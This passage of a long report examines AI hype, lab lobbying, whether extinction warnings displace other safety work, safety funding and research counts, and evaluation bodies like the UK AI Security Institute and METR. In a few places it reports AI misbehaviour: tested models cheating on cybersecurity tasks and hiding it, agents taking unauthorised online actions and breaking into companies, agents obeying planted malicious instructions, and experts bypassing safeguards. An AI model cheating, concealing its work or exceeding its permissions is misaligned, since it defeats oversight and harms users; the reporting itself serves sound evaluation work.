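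OpenAI gave up something more valuable, at least for a time. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Altman postponed the company's stock market listing beyond 2026, saying that it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons too. Anthropic did not postpone its listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but takes this as a sign that it comes second to his commercial ambitions.

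Frightening customers is unlikely to help sell them software for writing emails. Curi mentions a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society. A warning might still impress a general or a bank that wants the most powerful system available, but nobody has shown how many buyers think this way.

The third claim is the weakest. The warnings came before the products. Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk in 2011, Altman wrote about the danger in 2015, and Amodei worked on AI accidents in 2016. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei named AI companies themselves as a tier of risk, and called this "somewhat awkward" for someone who ran one. The charge also cannot explain why some people give up their income to warn about AI. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after four months there, accusing the laboratories of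 "gambling with our lives".

Some episodes fit the accusation. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is primitive by today's standards, because people might misuse it. The decision brought wide publicity, and OpenAI released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023, Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and also incorporated a new AI company, which could have used the pause to catch up.

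Amodei's view of that letter is harder to explain by self-interest. He now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But his position at the time did not suit his company. The letter would have stopped only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Anthropic, which was behind, could have caught up with OpenAI. His change of position does suit Anthropic, which in Karpf's judgement was ahead by September 2026, because a general slowdown might help it keep its lead.

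### What rules the companies backed and fought

The fourth claim is the most serious, because even a sincere person can ask for self-serving rules. Karpf argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing that the company already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs at the companies if they earn a fraction of what the staff there earn, and that they will depend on the companies if the companies pay them well. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

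Sacks and Karpf make the same charge, but Sacks uses it to argue for fewer rules and Karpf uses it to argue that the government should enforce stronger ones. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) similarly thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Whether rules would shut out small companies depends on which companies they cover. In June Anthropic proposed rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but only if the developer earned over $500m a year from AI or spent over $1bn a year on research (Quartz, 2026). If complying cost every company $5m a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company just over the $500m threshold and 0.01% from one that earns $50bn. Sacks is therefore right that fixed costs favour the largest companies, but these thresholds would put medium-sized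 rivals at a disadvantage rather than start-ups.

According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that exemptions for companies with less than $500m in revenue spare them the regulatory burden. The exemptions also weaken the case for safety, because small models that anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too.

A better test of capture is what companies say about preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own. A company that wanted to protect itself would favor a mild federal law, a ban on stricter state laws and a shield against lawsuits. In his November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei asked for nearly the reverse. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas and did not think compliance should protect a company from liability for harm. But Anthropic has not been consistent. In October it published a bill that included preemption, and one of its officials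 then retreated from parts of it.

The accusation fits OpenAI better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods the rest of the framework depended on. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI also opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100m to train. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

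Political donations show the same difference. Leading the Future, a campaign fund started in August 2025 with more than $100m, opposes strict state laws on AI. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to a group that supports regulation. In November 2026 Brockman and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Either Brockman had changed his mind or he wanted the federal government alone to set the limits.

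In September, Sacks had dared the laboratories to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has partly done so. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted a wait of 14 days before a new model may help improve the next. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. But Sacks's challenge isn't a fair test of sincerity, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is the reason for having a law. Some agreements between competitors may also be illegal without the government's help.

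### The fear of losing to China

People who accuse others of alarmism about AI often use alarm themselves. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race with China was effectively over if American companies could not train on copyrighted works while Chinese developers could. OpenAI was presenting a commercial dispute with authors and publishers as a matter of national survival. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law, as its first target and warned that such laws would help China win.

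Others present the warnings as the danger. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) described the bill's measures as among the most radical in American legislative history. This criticism of the bill may be right, but the title is itself a warning about a large harm, authoritarianism.

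The race argument has three premises: that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will gain a decisive advantage, that China will not slow down if the United States does, and that the world would be worse off if China came first. The conclusion is that Americans should not slow down. People who expect AI to bring abundance and people who expect it to cause extinction can both accept the first premise. Amodei accepts all three but draws a different conclusion. He thinks American companies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies, and he wants to lengthen that lead by restricting chip exports.

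The United States can do the necessary safety work and stay ahead only if the work takes less time than its lead. A nine-month lead, for example, would allow six months of work. Lifland thinks the work would take many years, far longer than the lead, so he wants an international agreement. If he is right, winning the race would not be worth much either, because the winner could not control the machine it had built. The usual version of the race argument assumes that the first country to build such a machine can also direct it.

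American policy has not consistently treated the race with China as decisive, and fear of China has been used more readily to oppose safety rules than to oppose exports. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, then among its most powerful, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters said the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but someone who believed that a few months' delay could lose the race would be unlikely to sell China the equipment for it.

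The fear has some basis, since China has capable laboratories and Berkowitz saw no comparable movement there to slow down. Some people who use the argument also accept safety measures. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" after Coxon's resignation and said that guardrails were needed.

### When large claims come true

Much of the case against AI hype rested on what language models could not do. Bareis explained that such models only predict likely sequences of words, so their trouble with facts and logic was not surprising. This was a fair criticism of how companies advertised ChatGPT in 2022 but a poor guide to what later models would do.

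On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 it had tried. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematics is an unusually good test of hype because a proof's validity does not depend on whether it impresses people, and a computer can often check every step.

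Calling a claim hype can mean that it is false or that the speaker lacked enough evidence for it. If the claim comes true, that refutes only the first charge. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the software industry. By June 2026, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* looked back over four years of progress, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. The prediction was wrong about the date and how widely the change would spread, but any critics who thought nothing like it would happen soon were also wrong.

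Some observers came to expect advanced AI sooner. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects several forecasts that moved the same way and notes that many sceptics remain.

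The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Such forecasts may differ partly because forecasters disagree about how far success on problems with checkable answers carries over to work whose quality nobody can judge quickly.

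*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 models that Google researchers published on 24 November, gives some support to the cautious side. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

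Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a model does each step correctly 97% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task without an error only about 54% of the time. Organisations have to redesign their work around that weakness, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption. Accurate accounts of the same technology can also differ. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and to write emails, while staff at Anthropic watch it exceed their most optimistic expectations.

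The mathematical results therefore weakened the third camp's view of what AI can do more than its view of how fast the economy will change. They can't settle the dispute between the other two camps, because those who promise abundance and those who warn of extinction had both predicted very capable machines. A machine's ability to prove theorems doesn't show whether it will do what people want.

### Why the truth need not lie halfway

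When two camps disagree this much, assuming that the truth lies in the middle rewards exaggeration, because the position of the middle depends on what the camps choose to say. If promoters put the chance of catastrophe at zero, their opponents can move the midpoint from 10% to 45% by claiming 90% instead of 20%, without any new evidence.

Even the way to average experts' estimates is ambiguous. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and another at 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 25%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is about 0.7%. These two averages would justify very different policies.

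The midpoint between two forecasts is sometimes the least likely outcome. Suppose one forecaster expects powerful AI in 2030 and another in 2040, so a planner prepares only for 2035. Powerful AI may arrive near the earlier date if progress in mathematics carries over to other work, and closer to the later date if it does not. The planner could be unready in the first case and have spent money too early in the second.

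In earlier disputes, measurement often gave an answer far from the midpoint between the two sides' claims. In the monarch dispute, the midpoint between the 44% death rate in Losey's laboratory and no harm at all was 22%, but field research put the loss at 0.6%.

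## Whether alarm about AI has displaced other safety work

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment, quotes that editorial and a *Washington Post* article from a week later about elite universities that had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Both pieces expressed the worry Nordmann had about nanotechnology, that a remote danger would use up people's limited concern.

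Warnings of extinction could displace lawmakers' attention, technical research on safety, and public concern about present harms such as biased hiring software. Evidence about one of these is little help in judging the others, because a voter can worry about two dangers at once, while legislators and researchers have limited time.

### Three experiments with news headlines

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested how alarm about AI affects public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run from February to June 2024. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read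 five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed probability with severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

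The warnings about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential warnings | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
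| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the warnings had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

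Six of the seven changes are increases, though just one of them is clearly larger than chance would explain. The only decrease, in perceived impact in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Critics of the warnings would expect this decrease, since biased software may seem minor to someone who has just read about extinction. But it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The figures from that study imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small fall remains possible but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

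In Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments have clear limits. Participants read a few short texts and answered straight away, so the results can't show the effect of years of such headlines. They rated each danger separately and could score them all highly, whereas a grants committee with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The participants were also members of the public, while the critics were worried about researchers, funders and officials as well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, likewise treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention have been diverted.

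### Which warnings move people to act

A second kind of test makes people choose between dangers. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

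Among the themes, jobs came first overall, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk also came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that want the public to demand AI regulation, partly to prevent catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show that anyone would have signed anything. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The test took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, and that disclosure may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

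Google search data also suggest that worry about extinction has taken little public attention away from other harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak at the time of the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

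### A finite pool of worry, or a radical flank

The critics' charge resembles an older idea in psychology, the finite pool of worry, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry and so worry less about other dangers when one worries them more. The psychologist Elke Weber used it to explain weak concern about climate change, citing among her examples a group of Argentine farmers who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics. The pandemic studies described earlier complicate the idea, since attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Hoes and Gilardi's result also fits a finite pool of attention better than a finite pool of worry. Someone who reads that AI could cause a catastrophe has a new reason to think it could do lesser damage too.

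Alarm about AI might help other safety work rather than displace it, through what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes moderates in the same movement more acceptable. Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose during the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. On this view, a call to ban superintelligence might make compulsory testing look like a reasonable compromise.

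Experiments give only limited support for applying this to AI. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported experiments in which 2,772 people read about invented animal rights or climate groups. A radical group increased support for a moderate one when it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only made radical demands. Most people who warn of extinction make radical demands by ordinary means, in books and open letters. An extreme group can also discredit its allies. Maynard, for example, complained that people dismissed every concern about nanoparticles as the work of Luddites. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading a call to ban superintelligence changes what people think of a modest rule.

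### Policy and donations after 2023

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge about policy into three claims that must all be true: politicians are focusing on future developments, warnings about existential risk caused that focus, and the focus has distracted them from current harms. It found the charge largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had not decreased and in some cases had grown.

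Events in 2023 mostly fit that conclusion. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, warned that October that talk of hypothetical harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". At the end of the month President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. The critics had a stronger case against the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects close to existential risk. The organisers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

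Donors also kept funding groups that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33m over three, nearly four times as much per year. On 1 November that year, ten American foundations promised more than $200m for similar work. But grants take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may date from before the warnings became prominent.

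Search data from that period are weaker evidence. A simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023 estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, campaigners and organisations, controlling for general interest in AI. The estimated effect was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender, negative for copyright and "AI ethics", and indistinguishable from zero for the other ten. The model assumes that nothing else drove several of these searches at once, which is unlikely in a year with so much news about AI.

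Governments did later weaken policy on AI's present harms. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the next month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Trump wanted fewer rules for AI companies, so his decision is weak evidence that alarm displaced other safety work. The British decision is harder for defenders of the warnings to dismiss, because ministers dropped bias to concentrate on the most serious risks.

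Arvind Narayanan, who thinks warnings of extinction are exaggerated, had made the distraction argument, but in April 2025 he said he had been wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy. He saw many cases since the Biden order in which people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

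If anyone has pushed academics aside, it is more likely to be companies than people alarmed about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI had nearly tripled, from 13% to 37%, while academia's had fallen to 15%.

### Following the money

Philanthropists now give far more to AI safety than they did when the public argument began. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent about $46m on AI safety in 2023. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of donors, puts the foundation's spending at $400m in 2025 and its expected spending at $1bn in 2026. The two sources may define AI safety differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the ninefold rise from 2023 to 2025.

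The donors in the bulletin gave about $550m in total in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8bn in 2026. These sums are rough because some money is counted twice when donors fund each other, and the forecast for Longview Philanthropy doubles its figure for the first half of the year. About $250m of the 2026 total would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its ability to fund safety work depends on the success of the company's products. Individual research groups have grown accordingly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to one technical group worth more than four times the entire Puerto Rico grant round of 2015.

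The donors' money is still small beside what investors spend on building AI. Stanford HAI puts private investment in American AI companies at $285.9bn in 2025, about $500 for every dollar from these donors. That ratio doesn't measure safety's share of AI research spending, because it leaves out safety research that companies and governments fund, and most of the investment buys things other than research.

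Displacement is easiest to look for within a single donor's budget. According to Longterm Wiki, AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8bn that Open Philanthropy gave from 2017 to 2024, and about 40% of the roughly $1bn it gave in 2025. The share going to all other causes therefore fell from about 88% to about 60%, but the amount they received rose from an average of about $310m a year to around $600m. Some individual causes may still have received less than before.

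The donors chose AI because they feared a catastrophe, so if AI did take money from other causes, it probably took it from work on other catastrophic risks. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* examined 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn, recommended for grants. AI received 86% of the money and biological risks received 7%. One year of data can't show whether biological risks used to get more.

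### Papers and people

Research papers give a longer record. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
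| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of three conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The total and the share both rose steeply, as complementarity predicts. The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Submissions for the 2023 conferences had closed before the extinction statement appeared, so alarm could have drawn researchers in. The timing is equally consistent with an effect from ChatGPT, which gave researchers a powerful system to test and companies a reason to care how it behaved.

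The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, defines safety research more broadly, including almost anything related to the safety or security of AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

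According to ETO's *AI safety* page, the number of safety articles with American authors rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest growth among the ten leading countries. The number with Chinese authors rose by 365%. If public alarm were the main cause of the growth, the American number might have risen faster, since most of the famous warnings came from the United States. But the United States started from a much higher base, and ETO counts only articles in English.

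The number of specialists has grown as well. In 2022 about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and another 100 on related policy and advocacy. By September 2025 the estimates had risen to 600 in technical work and 500 in policy and advocacy. These estimates cover only organisations that focus on AI safety, so they miss many university researchers. Policy and advocacy staff grew fivefold while technical staff doubled, which suggests that alarm about AI drew more people into policy and advocacy than into technical research.

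### Which topics grew

If extreme scenarios had displaced measurable hazards, they should dominate the conference papers. They don't. Five topics account for 81% of the 2,328 safety papers:

- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network (657 papers)
- Alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people intend (457)
- Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298)
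- Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286)
- Safeguards against misuse (199)

Researchers can study all of these on existing systems, and people who disagree about superintelligence can use the results.

Work closer to the extinction debate is rare at these conferences. Only 34 papers concerned models that scheme or deceive, nine concerned control (ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm), and three concerned biological risks. The proportions would look different elsewhere, because much of this research appears in blog posts, company reports and papers never submitted to a conference. Still, researchers in the most prominent part of the field worked mostly on tractable safety questions.

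### What would have happened without the alarm

Some of the growth would have come anyway. A company can't sell a chatbot that insults customers or explains how to make a bomb, so ChatGPT's success alone would have created demand for alignment training and red-teaming. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 with available text in 2026. Without those 150, safety's share of accepted papers would still have been about 7%.

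That calculation probably understates the alarm's effect. Many researchers without such links use methods developed by people worried about AI, including learning from human preferences, which Christiano and his colleagues worked out in 2017. Others may have chosen the subject because of the warnings without taking money from a safety funder. The compilers also estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links.

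The philanthropic money is easier to attribute to alarm about AI. Tallinn and the main donors behind Coefficient Giving were supporting work on catastrophic risks from AI long before ChatGPT. If they had not feared those risks, they would probably have spent the money on other causes, such as pandemics or global health, and there is little reason to think research on biased algorithms would have received it.

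### Whether the agenda was skewed

A field can grow and still neglect the harms that matter most, so rising totals are only a partial answer to the critics. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability. The companies concentrated their research on training and testing models before release, and left ethics and bias to the universities.

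Strauss and colleagues also searched the papers for harms from products already in use, using keywords for subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned them. None of the papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families were already suing the companion service Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

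The gap is real, but the percentages make it look larger than it is because they are shares of all research on generative AI, and only 16% of the company papers concerned safety in any form. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. Commercial incentives alone could explain most of the gap. A company that publishes evidence that its product is addictive helps the lawyers who sue it, and outside researchers can't see how customers use the product. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing Anthropic, whose founders feared a catastrophe, with Meta, whose chief AI scientist for most of the period dismissed the idea. If alarm caused the neglect, Meta should have studied deployed products more than Anthropic did.

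Other critics make a similar complaint about who sets priorities. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the review of chatbots as people, argue that influential agendas for governing AI leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. A 2023 article in Scientific American objected that too many AI publications came from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. That objection applies to promotion of AI at least as much as to alarm about it.

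The effect on careers is harder to assess. The *Washington Post* article described students at universities such as Stanford who had taken up AI risk. A talented student who studies deceptive models is not studying biased ones, but nobody has established what those students would otherwise have done. Most AI researchers do not seem preoccupied with the subject. Ananya Karanam of University College London wrote in October 2025 that her team had asked more than 4,000 of them what kept them up at night, and she described their answers as "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction.

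The researchers who study AI's present harms are also largely separate from those who study its future ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating what capable systems might do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers, also describes two fields that work in parallel with little exchange. This separation makes it less likely that one field grew by taking researchers from the other.

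Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the hostility between the two groups is itself harmful, because personal attacks can crowd out mixed or uncertain positions and put off newcomers who might otherwise work on problems the fields share, such as transparency and irreproducible results. They offer no count of people who left or stayed away. The conference data could test part of the critics' case, because the classifier also had a category for ethics and fairness. Yearly figures for that category would show whether such research lost ground as safety papers multiplied.

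## Institutions that turned the AI dispute into measurements, 2023 to 2026

People who disagree about where AI is heading can still accept the same measurement if an institution chooses a narrow question and a repeatable method before anyone knows the result. The question might be whether a model can find the security flaws in a given set of programs. The institution also has to report its uncertainty, so that readers can tell which opinions the result rules out. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar in 1975, when they disagreed about the danger but agreed to match containment to it.

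Someone who expects AI to cause extinction and someone who expects it to bring abundance could both accept that a model completes half of a set of four-hour tasks, and still disagree about whether to slow AI down. But neither could then simply assert a different figure. How much an institution can narrow the dispute this way depends on what it measures, who uses the results, and whether anyone can refuse it access.

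### The British and American institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced £100m for a taskforce on powerful AI models, and that November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It hired researchers from leading laboratories, and companies let it test some models before release. The institute measures how much models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, how well they act on their own, and how easily attackers can get round their safeguards.

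The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 showed that models' success rate on beginner-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from about one in ten in early 2024 to about half. The institute's experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed had grown from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

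In 2026 the institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most did not admit it when asked. A British evaluation also found that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

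The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested a model from each company.

Both governments changed their institutes' names and missions in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, dropped bias from its remit and gained a team on criminal misuse. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties included evaluating foreign AI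 systems and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

That September the centre published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek's models were weaker on most tests. Agents running on its most secure model were about 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions that the testers had planted in the agents' tasks. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. The centre had a clear interest in that conclusion, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders could check much of the work.

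In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating powerful models, but it is not releasing the framework to the public (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. Companies could train models to pass tests they had seen, and an attacker might learn something from a detailed test of weapons knowledge. But sceptics have little reason to accept a result when nobody outside the government can inspect the method behind it.

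### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI summit in Britain in November 2023 commissioned a review of the evidence on AI's risks, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The review's first full edition, the International AI Safety Report, appeared in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Governments could comment on drafts, but the writers decided the content. The report summarizes published research and makes no policy recommendations.

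Bengio has warned of extinction himself, so critics could suspect the report of leaning that way. But its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks them exaggerated. Where experts disagreed, the report described their positions instead of averaging them. It said that some experts consider it implausible that people could lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. An average would have hidden the third group's reasoning. The weakness of this method is that readers can't tell how many experts hold each view, or which of them have the best evidence.

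An annual review also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI announced much better results on reasoning tests after the 2025 edition was finished, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team then published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It treated a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration as all plausible in the years to 2030. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

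### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research was needed. They came from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from Chinese universities, and from government institutes in several countries. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May, divided the work into three parts: measuring a system's risks, building systems that do what their designers intend, and monitoring and correcting systems once they are in use.

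This is a middle-ground agenda because even someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming wants to know whether a model does what its designers intended. The participants also explained why rivals might share results, noting that competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because a crash damages confidence in all of them.

But the Consensus had no budget, and it listed dozens of topics without ranking them, so a laboratory could endorse it without changing its plans. The number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences was already growing in 2024, so later growth is not evidence that the document had any influence.

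### How a time horizon works

Ordinary test scores track AI progress poorly over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. The evaluator METR wanted a measure that would work for both weak and strong models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends.

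The researchers therefore began by timing people. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 attempts, which covered most of the 170 tasks and took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though the researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. In one three-second task, a person picks out which of four files is a shell script (a short program of commands). In an eight-hour task, the person makes a program for testing financial trades run much faster.

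Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

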